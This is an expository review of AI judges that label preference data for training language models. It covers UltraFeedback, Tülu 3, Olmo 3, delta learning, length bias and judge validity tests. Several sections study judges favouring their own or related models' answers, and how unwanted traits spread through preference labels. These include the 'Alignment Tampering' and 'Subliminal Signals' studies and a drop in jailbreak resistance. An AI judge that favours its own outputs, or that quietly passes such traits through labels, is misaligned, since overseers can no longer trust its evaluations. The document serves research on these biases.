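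Cui and colleagues split quality into aspects to make each question to the judge less ambiguous. Averaging the scores brings back some of the ambiguity, because a strength in one aspect can make up for a failure in another. An answer with 2 for truthfulness and 5 for the other three aspects averages 4.25 and beats an answer with 4 on all four. Four whole-number scores from 1 to 5 also have only 17 possible averages, so good answers can easily tie, and one point on one aspect can decide a pair.

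### What checks of the labels found

Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from chat tests, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a student on 59.7% of pairs on average, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Any two students agreed with each other on 55% to 58%. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote more often, on 68.6% of pairs, probably because one student's mistake seldom decides a majority.

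GPT-4 was therefore about as good as another annotator, in a task on which annotators often disagreed. The results are less reassuring for the chat tests, in which Cui and colleagues compared a model trained with UltraFeedback against older OpenAI models. People and GPT-4 gave the model similar win rates on average, but only because their differences cancelled out.

| Verdicts on the trained model | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
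|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct: wins | 68.1% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| Evol-Instruct: ties | 17.6% | 8.8% | 1.4% |
| UltraChat: wins | 46.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| UltraChat: ties | 19.5% | 17.1% | 6.8% |
| Average wins, including AlpacaEval | 64.3% | 67.3% | 76.1% |

GPT-4 gave the model 11 points fewer than people did on one test and 15 more on another. Both judges also called fewer ties than people did. If a judge does the same when it labels training data, it will pick winners in pairs that people consider equal.

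Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, the reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. A second reward model led to similar conclusions. The researchers then selected pairs from all five datasets, partly by these scores. The mixture was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

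A reward model can also be wrong, though. If it and the labels were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 75% agreement would mean each was right about 85% of the time. But a shared bias would also raise their agreement.

### Tülu 3 adds the policy's own answers

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an updated version of the pipeline, with newer models in the pool and GPT-4o as the judge. The team kept UltraFeedback's rule of rejecting a random lower-scoring answer. For some prompts, they paired an answer from the policy with one from another model. Benchmark results were better with these on-policy pairs, although they made up only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs used for the 8-billion-parameter model.

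Adding new prompts also improved performance more than adding pairs for existing prompts. When the team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by forming more pairs from the same four answers per prompt, average performance hardly changed.

The choice of judge made little difference either. Five judges labelled the same answers to 10,000 prompts, and the team trained a model on each set of labels. The models' average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Perhaps the five judges were about equally good, or the benchmark scores hardly depended on the choice of judge.

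Another experiment makes the second explanation more plausible. The team generated more than 66,000 pairs whose prompts contained constraints that code can check, and ran the checks on the chosen answers. Only about 26,000 passed, so in about 60% of the pairs, the answer that GPT-4o had scored highest, partly for following instructions, did not follow them. GPT-4o may still have picked the best answer in cases where all four failed. But adding only the verified pairs raised the score on IFEval, a test of such constraints, by one point, and the team used the unverified pairs in its final mixture.

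### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

If a chosen answer can fail its instructions and still be useful, its absolute quality may matter less than one would expect. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training depends mainly on the difference, or delta, between the two answers in a pair. A model can improve as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in some informative way, even if the model can already write a better answer than either.

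To test this, the researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by fine-tuning on the chosen answers or with DPO on the pairs. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
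| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Fine-tuning a model on chosen answers from weaker models teaches it to write like those models, so it gets worse. DPO uses the same chosen answers but also pushes the model away from even weaker answers. Both models improved slightly with DPO.

A toy experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it stayed at about 6. The model had learned from the pairs to write more headings, rather than to write exactly three.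 The same could happen with any feature that regularly separates chosen from rejected answers, including one that the judge wasn't supposed to reward.

The researchers then removed the judge from the Tülu 3 recipe. They kept its prompts and its starting model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, so the labels depended only on which model was bigger. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 data raised it to 63.0, with answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels.

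To see how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers needs to be, Geng and colleagues repeated the training with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o scored samples of the answers on a five-point scale. Results improved as the average score gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training made the model worse in two pairings, where the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's answers were chosen over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. In both cases, it lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers suspect that this is especially harmful when even the rejected answer is much better than what the model being trained would write.

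They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler model, a classifier that sorts points into two classes. Each classifier corresponds to a direction θ, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the ideal direction θ\*. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels over those of a weaker teacher. On average, each training step moves it in the direction

θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c is the better teacher and θ_r the weaker one, both scaled to length 1. Since θ_c is closer to the ideal, the difference points partly towards θ\*, even if both teachers are poor. The rest of it consists of the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, these are unlikely to line up with the student's own errors, so they do little damage at first.

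The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it can be tiny. For example, if a student is right 80% of the time, its teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, and all their errors point in unrelated directions, the student peaks at about 80.2%. Training past that point lowers its accuracy, which would eventually fall to about 57%, below either teacher. The language models gained much more than this, so the theorem explains why weak pairs can help but not why they helped so much.

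### Why a better judge didn't help Olmo 3 at first

OLMo 2's preference data came from a pipeline nearly identical to Tülu 3's. For the chat version of Olmo 3, the team upgraded the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and used newer models to write the answers. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compared the results on nine benchmarks, starting each time from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

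| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer judge and answer models | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Same, always including weak models | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Same, with the lowest-scoring answer rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Large model over small model, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Judged pairs and no-judge pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 |

The upgrade did not raise the average. Ettinger and colleagues think the new answer models were so good that chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. They therefore made the rejected answers worse by including answers from weak models in every set and rejecting the lowest-scoring answer instead of a random lower one. Together these changes added two points to the average.

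The judge probably also made fewer mistakes on the new pairs, because it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than from another good one. The experiment can't separate this advantage of a wider gap from the first.

The upgrade did raise the AlpacaEval score by 12 points. AlpacaEval is the only one of the nine benchmarks on which a language model compares chat answers. The other eight use answer keys or automatic checks, and most of those scores fell or barely moved. Whether the new judge and answers were an improvement depends on which kind of test one trusts to measure helpfulness.

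For the no-judge pairs, the team took answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, a far wider gap in size than in Geng and colleagues' best pairing. The preference data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 consisted entirely of such pairs. In a test on an early version, further fine-tuning on the 32B model's answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. On some benchmarks, scores peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then declined or stopped improving, so the team tuned the size of the dataset.

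### Keeping answers short

Length bias entered the Olmo 3 data from both sources. The GPT judge tended to favour longer answers, and the large Qwen model tended to write them. Before any filtering, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one by at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the judged pairs, and by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the pairs made without a judge.

This doesn't always happen with pairs made by rule. In Geng and colleagues' best set, the chosen answers were slightly shorter than the rejected ones, partly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. When the researchers had GPT-4o relabel those pairs, the resulting model's answers on AlpacaEval were about 200 characters longer.

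Tülu 3 dealt with length in the training formula. In ordinary DPO, a long answer can influence the loss more than a short one because it has more tokens. If the policy raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the total rises by 4 for a 400-token answer and by 1 for a 100-token answer. *Tulu 3* divides each answer's log-ratio by its length, |y|:

L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − (β/|y⁻|) log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

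Both answers now contribute 0.01 before multiplying by β. This removes an effect of length from the calculation, but the labels may still favour long answers.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues changed the data instead. In the chat and multi-turn parts, they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. This filter discards pairs in which length might have decided the verdict, but it also discards those in which the better answer needed to be much longer, and it doesn't correct the verdicts on the pairs that remain.

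Scores fell on some benchmarks, especially in maths, where longer working helps. But in informal trials the team almost always preferred the model with shorter answers, and they chose it despite its lower scores. It was also a better starting point for the reinforcement learning that followed.

### When the policy's own answers help

The policy wrote none of the answers in the no-judge pairs, so on-policy data can't be essential. Whether it helps seems to depend on the policy. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback's prompts, using either the dataset's answers or each model's own. The same reward model, PairRM, labelled both sets. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

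| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback's answers | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| The model's own answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |

Llama, the strongest of the three models, improved more when trained on its own answers. Zephyr improved more when trained on UltraFeedback's answers, but only in the first round. After one round on UltraFeedback, a second round on the same kind of data brought it to 23.8%, while a second round on its own answers brought it to 33.3%. Phi-2 did slightly worse with its own answers throughout.

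Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages, in which a model first needs varied answers to learn what the labels reward, and later needs good ones to refine what it does. The account fits the toy problem of Sharma and colleagues, in which a weak model rarely gave the judge a really good answer to choose. It also suggests training on other models' answers first and the policy's own later. But the evidence for the stages comes mainly from AlpacaEval, and Phi-2 improved so little with either kind of data that its results are little help in judging which is better.

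Teams can also choose which answers to send to the judge. In Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues' *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), 30 models answer each prompt, and a reward model predicts every answer's quality with a margin of uncertainty. One of the selection methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest difference that is still plausible:

the pair (a, b) with the highest σ(upper bound for a − lower bound for b)

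Suppose the predicted rewards are 1.0 ± 0.2 for answer A, −0.5 ± 0.3 for B and 0.0 ± 1.2 for C. The largest possible difference between A and B is 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2.0, and between A and C it is 1.2 − (−1.2) = 2.4. The method therefore sends A and C to the judge, even though B has the lowest predicted reward, because C's reward could be as low as −1.2. The judge's verdict then helps retrain the reward model before the next batch.

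With this kind of selection, Melikidze and colleagues matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. The risk is that selection will concentrate the judge's biases, because the reward model learns from the judge. If the judge favours long answers, the pairs with the largest predicted differences will tend to be those with one long answer and one short one.

Melikidze and colleagues also report that pairing a large model's answer with a small model's works well only for DPO. Geng and colleagues had found that such pairs gave a gain of 5.2 points with SimPO, a related algorithm, which was one point less than with DPO. The two studies used different Qwen models, so the disagreement may come from the pairs and not the algorithm.

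### What a benchmark gain says about the judge

A six-point rise in benchmark average after training on a judge's labels is weak evidence that the judge can recognise helpful answers, because worse labels might have produced as large a gain. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the Tülu 3 starting model gained 5.8 points from data labelled by GPT-4o and 6.2 from data labelled by a rule that doesn't depend on the answers' text. When GPT-4o relabelled the rule's pairs, it reversed about a fifth of them, and the average fell by half a point.

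It isn't evidence that the judge was wrong, either, because larger models usually do write better answers. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of pairs, so both may reflect quality to some extent. The direction of the labels also matters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 63.9 to 64.3 when trained to prefer its own answers to a smaller Llama's, and fell to 63.2 with the labels reversed. Labels have to be right more often than not, but a crude rule can achieve that, and random errors mostly average out.

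The best evidence for using a judge comes from Olmo 3, where training on judged and no-judge pairs together worked better than training on either alone. The average score was 60.4, compared with 57.6 without the judged pairs, which suggests that they added something the rule's pairs lacked. About two thirds of that gain came from a single reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9, and without it the average gain is only about one point. Scores also rose by 4.4 points on IFEval and 3.7 on AlpacaEval, which are closer to what people mean by helpfulness. But the judged pairs included answers from many models, while the rule's pairs came mostly from two, so the gain might come from that variety rather than from the judge's verdicts. Testing this would require training on the same varied answers with labels from a simple rule.

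Preferring the larger model's answers also fails where the larger model is worse. Qwen 2.5 3B resists 57.6% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 71.1% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training the Tülu 3 starting model to prefer the 3B model's answers over the 1.5B model's lowered its resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%, while its general benchmark average rose by six points. A team can instead ask a judge about safety. However, the four aspects that GPT-4o scored for Tülu 3 did not include harmlessness, and training on those labels lowered resistance to 79.1%.

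## Judges related to the model they score

GPT-4 scored every answer in UltraFeedback, including some it had written. If GPT-4 favours its own answers, the labels reward its style as well as the quality of the answers, and models trained on them learn both. Other ties between judge and policy are less visible. The two may be the same model, as in the self-rewarding loop, or share a base model, or one may have been trained on the other's output.

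The effect of a judge's relation to the model it scores depends on which answers it compares. When a model judges two of its own samples, a fixed bonus for its own writing applies to both and cancels out, though the model may still favour the more typical sample. When the answers come from several models, as in UltraFeedback, only one answer in the pair gets the bonus, which can decide the label. The same applies when a judge compares a trained policy with another model.

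### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge that picks its own answer in 90% of comparisons may be biased, or it may write better answers than its rivals. Self-preference is the part of that rate that answer quality doesn't explain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines it as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model. For example, if a judge picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and a comparable model's wrong answers 35% of the time, its self-preference is five percentage points. The remaining 35 points reflect how hard the questions are to judge.

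Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, keep the answer fixed and change the judge:

self-preference = average place other judges give an answer − place its own model gives it

Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the model names hidden and the order shuffled. The average places below are derived from the published win rates and overall rankings.

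| Judge | Share of rivals it ranked below itself | Place it gave itself | Place others gave it | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
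| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked themselves higher than the others ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The Qwen models usually ranked themselves near the bottom, but still higher than the others did, so win rates alone would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the others ranked it second on average, so its self-preference could hardly have been larger.

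Hiding the names does little to prevent self-preference. When the researchers revealed them on a subset of questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made almost no difference.

The measure compares each model's judgements with those of other models, because the physicians' review of the answers is still incomplete. If one model identifies a drug interaction that the other seven miss, it will mention the interaction in its answer and rank that answer highly, and the measure will count this correct verdict as bias. Each model probably gets some things right that the others miss, so part of the 1.22 places may be deserved.

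### Equally good answers, and relatives' answers

Another way to remove the confound is to compare only answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, 2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 prompts. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The 20 models then judged these pairs in both orders. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose an arbitrary answer both times when neither was its own.

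LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, which gives a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, so its self-preference was −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. Claude's negative result could mean that it underrates its own answers, or that GPT-5 and Gemini overrate them. The paired answers are equal only according to those two judges, whose scores had a correlation of 0.66.

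The researchers also tried to reduce the bias in four models that strongly favoured their own answers. Each model chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of giving one overall verdict, and the answer chosen on most of these criteria won. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but most of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, where it fell by 69.9%. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning first didn't reliably help.

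Judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models on 194 prompts, with no judge scoring its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of its support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1%. Both gaps are 7.6 percentage points, and the average gap across the four families was 6.7 points.

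Holding the candidate fixed and changing the judge keeps differences in answer quality out of the estimate. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families instead gives a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The true preference may be larger than 6.7 points, because more than half of the verdicts changed when the answers swapped places and the researchers counted those pairs as ties.

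### Why familiar text may score well

If judges favour their own answers without seeing any names, something in the text must set those answers apart. One proposal is that judges favour text they find probable. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds each token easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because it samples them from its own probabilities. Related models learn similar probabilities, so they can easily predict each other's answers too. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did.

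Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability each judge assigned to the answers it compared. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%.

This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Good answers may also be easier to predict, in which case a judge that correctly favoured good answers would also tend to favour familiar ones. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

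Familiarity also explains only some of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined how judges choose between answers in different languages. For one judge, the correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The languages of the answers affected the verdict even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

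In a self-rewarding loop, a judge's bias towards probable text could do harm even though both answers come from the same model. If the judge scored only by familiarity, it would give the reward that Fu and colleagues analysed, which does not depend on quality.

### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a model trained on the judge's output, even if the two have different architectures and makers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

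For two students and their two teachers, the leakage score of one student is

(wins from its own teacher − average wins from both teachers) / average wins from both teachers

and the researchers averaged this over the two students. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student and Gemini gives that same student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini. If the two students were evenly matched, that would mean each teacher gave its own student about 62% of the wins. The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, but this doesn't rule out bias in either. Two teachers with the same preferences would also score zero, because each would favour the other's student as much as its own.

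The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, again using GPT and Gemini judges.

| Relation of judge to writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
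| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

Preference leakage extends self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own answers, to answers from student models trained on output from the judge or a related model. This connection is harder to detect because developers seldom disclose all their training data. The judges recognised their students' answers little better than chance, although a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Style seems to account for part of the bias. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the preference leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

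All these students had imitated their teacher's writing. In preference training, the judge only chooses between answers that the student wrote. Li and colleagues also tested this case, using DPO on each judge's labels, and the score was only 5.2%. That is reassuring for AI feedback, but the result comes from a single pair of judges and one student. Even a small bias can matter when the same model labels the data and judges the results, and the training methods being compared have win rates that differ by two or three points.

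### Judges that learn from a teacher's verdicts

Calls to a large judge are expensive, so teams often train a small one on its verdicts. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral 7B on GPT-4's verdicts and another on GPT-3.5's. The two judges were about equally accurate on a standard set of human comparisons, at 70.0% and 69.5%.

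The researchers also tested the judges on pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer on purpose, for instance by including factual errors, and another model had written the better one. The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts chose correctly in 18.2% of these pairs, compared with 26.9% for the one trained on GPT-3.5's. Mistral was right in only 32.2% before any training as a judge, so GPT-4's flawed answers already misled it, and learning from GPT-4's verdicts made this worse.

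GPT-4's verdicts came with written explanations, which carried some of the bias. When the researchers kept only the examples on which both teachers had chosen the same answer, the judge trained on GPT-4's explanations was still less accurate, at 18.0% against 23.0% for the judge trained on the other teacher's. They then used a second model to help filter out doubtful labels and rewrite the explanations with more attention to serious flaws. This raised accuracy to 39.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

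### Values that come with the base model

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, and it can keep some of that model's values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, all meant to represent human preferences and built on either Llama or Gemma. The researchers gave them 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabulary as a reply.

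They then used word lists from psychology to compare two groups of values. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than reward models built on Gemma did. The differences were medium-sized. Before any preference training, Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

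To check that the base model was responsible, Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. On another preference dataset, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that many pairs didn't close the gap between a Qwen reward model and the other two.

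The experiments use one-word replies, which are very unlike ordinary answers, and they don't measure how much these differences between reward models would change a trained policy. But the differences mean that two teams can use the same judge and labels and still end up with reward models that differ in values.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a judge's unrelated traits passed to a model through preference labels alone.

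### When a trait accompanies good answers

Even an unbiased judge can strengthen an unwanted trait if the policy's better answers tend to have it. Suppose a policy mentions a certain brand in 80% of its good answers and 20% of its bad ones, and the judge always picks the good answer. When it compares a good answer with a bad one, the brand appears only in the chosen answer in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and only in the rejected one in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A reward model that scored answers only by whether they mention the brand would therefore be right in 16 out of 17 pairs where just one answer mentions it. A reward model can also learn to recognise a brand name much more easily than quality.

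In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then ranked the policy's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The word appeared only in the chosen answer in 41.2% of pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.1%.

Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its labels scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. After DPO on the labels, practically every answer contained the word, up from 19% before.

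Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples raised the word's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2% when answers with the word were only slightly better, but didn't raise it when they were no better. People who labelled a sample of pairs produced nearly the same imbalance as GPT-4.1, so human labels would not have prevented the problem. Outside reward models that penalized the word also made it more frequent, because they selected the better answers.

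Hahm and colleagues leave open whether links this strong arise in ordinary training. Length is a plausible example, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

### Bringing in other judges

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from another model family. This removes the direct relationship, although a model from a different company may still have learned from models related to the policy. A team that must use a related judge can correct its verdicts afterwards. In a test by Li and colleagues on pairs that people had labelled, GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student models' answers more often than it wrongly rejected them, by 17.8 percentage points. Calibrating GPT-4's output on a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, while changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers didn't help.

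A panel of judges from several model families limits the influence of each. But Awuni and colleagues found that when only one candidate had a judge from its own family on the panel, 18.5% of outcomes changed compared with a balanced panel of all four families. The balanced panel wasn't very accurate. On items where two human annotators agreed, it matched them 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common label.

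Panels work best when their members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10%. If half of each judge's errors are on pairs that all three get wrong, the majority is wrong on about 13%, and adding more judges that also get those pairs wrong cannot bring this below 10%. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli whose title, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, summarizes the problem.

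Models from different makers are likely to share errors, since they learn from much of the same internet text and often from each other's output. Favouring longer answers could be one of these errors. In Ansari and colleagues' rankings, which pooled judges from four makers, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may deserve some of that advantage, but replacing one of these judges with another wouldn't show how much.

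Human checks provide evidence that doesn't come from related models, and they are affordable if people label only a small share of the pairs. The sample should include pairs on which the judges agree as well as pairs on which they disagree, because the judges may all make the same error. People have biases too, but a team can look for some of the judges' shared errors without treating anyone's verdict as the truth. It can change one feature of an answer that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether the verdict changes.

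## Testing whether a judge measures what it is asked to measure

A judge is biased if its verdict changes when an irrelevant feature of an answer changes. But a judge whose verdict never changes may be no better, because it might be ignoring the answers. To find out whether a judge measures quality, researchers also have to make an answer slightly worse and check that the verdict changes.

### Two conditions for a valid judge

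Chen and colleagues built a test on both requirements. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x. Let T be an edit that preserves the construct, such as new formatting when the question is about accuracy, and let U be a small edit that alters it. The two measures are

S = P( J(T(x)) = J(x) )

R = P( J(U(x)) ≠ J(x) )

where P is the probability over texts and edits. S is the judge's invariance and R its sensitivity to the construct. A valid judge has values close to 1 for both. Whether an edit preserves the construct depends on the question. More formal wording shouldn't change a verdict on accuracy, but it should change one on tone. The size of the edit is no guide either, since deleting the single word "may" can turn a careful claim into a false one.

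Chen and colleagues always report S and R together because a single number can't show what is wrong with a judge. A judge that gives every text the same verdict (S = 1, R = 0) and one that changes its verdict after any edit (S = 0, R = 1) are both useless, yet both average 0.5. Multiplying S by R would give them both zero, but the product still can't distinguish between different faults. A judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.32 overlooks real faults in a text, while one with the values reversed reacts to trivial edits, and both have the same average and the same product.

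S and R also depend on how readily a judge changes its verdict. The researchers had each judge grade texts on a scale and turned the grades into verdicts with a cut-off. Moving the cut-off can raise one value while lowering the other, so they compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90.

### Seven judges and overclaiming

The construct in this study was overclaiming, which means stating more than the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "the method may improve performance in this basin". Replacing "this basin" with "all basins" would be an overclaim because it widens the claim, and so would deleting "may", because it makes the claim more certain.

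One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and a third did the judging, so no family assessed its own work. Three human annotators decided which sentence in each pair, if either, went beyond the evidence, without knowing which had been edited. The researchers left this decision to people because of a problem in an earlier version, where the checking model had to confirm that each edit widened the claim. It rejected all 12 sound edits that made a claim more certain, each time identifying the change but classing it as unimportant. Testing judges only on edits that a model already recognises as widening the claim would have overstated the judges' accuracy.

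The annotators labelled 478 pairs, and any two of them agreed on about 85%. After the researchers removed pairs whose edit hadn't had the intended effect, 246 construct-altering and 96 construct-preserving edits remained. Across seven judges and four domains, S averaged 0.945 and R only 0.319. The table shows most of the edit types.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
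| Changing "some" to "all", or "often" to "always" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Deleting the conditions of the observation | Yes | 37.9% |
| Adding an unsupported "substantially" or "consistently" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Deleting a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Using more formal wording | No | 5.3% |
| Changing the formatting | No | 2.9% |

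Judges detected a change from "some" to "all" a little less than half the time, and the deletion of a hedge about one time in five. They were somewhat sensitive to overclaiming, since edits that altered the construct being judged changed the verdict nearly six times as often as edits that preserved it. But a judge that looks very stable can still miss most of the changes it is supposed to detect.

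R ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so leading models may do better. The cut-off also misses some of what a judge detects, because a grade can fall without crossing it. A judge that sees both versions side by side, as in most preference labelling, might notice more.

The average S is probably too high. The researchers dropped both edits that lengthened a sentence, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether added detail changes what a sentence claims. The reported invariance therefore doesn't cover changes in length, the best-known weakness of judges. Chen and colleagues also predict that a majority vote over repeated verdicts would raise S but not R, though they haven't tested this.

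### From overclaiming to helpfulness

These results are only indirect evidence about how well a judge measures helpfulness. Overclaiming does make an answer less helpful, because medical advice that leaves out a necessary "may" can mislead a patient. But two answers sampled from a policy usually differ by much more than one word, and a judge that misses a deleted hedge might still notice a missing step in a recipe. Sensitivity to helpfulness is also harder to test, since annotators would have to agree on which small edits make an answer less helpful.

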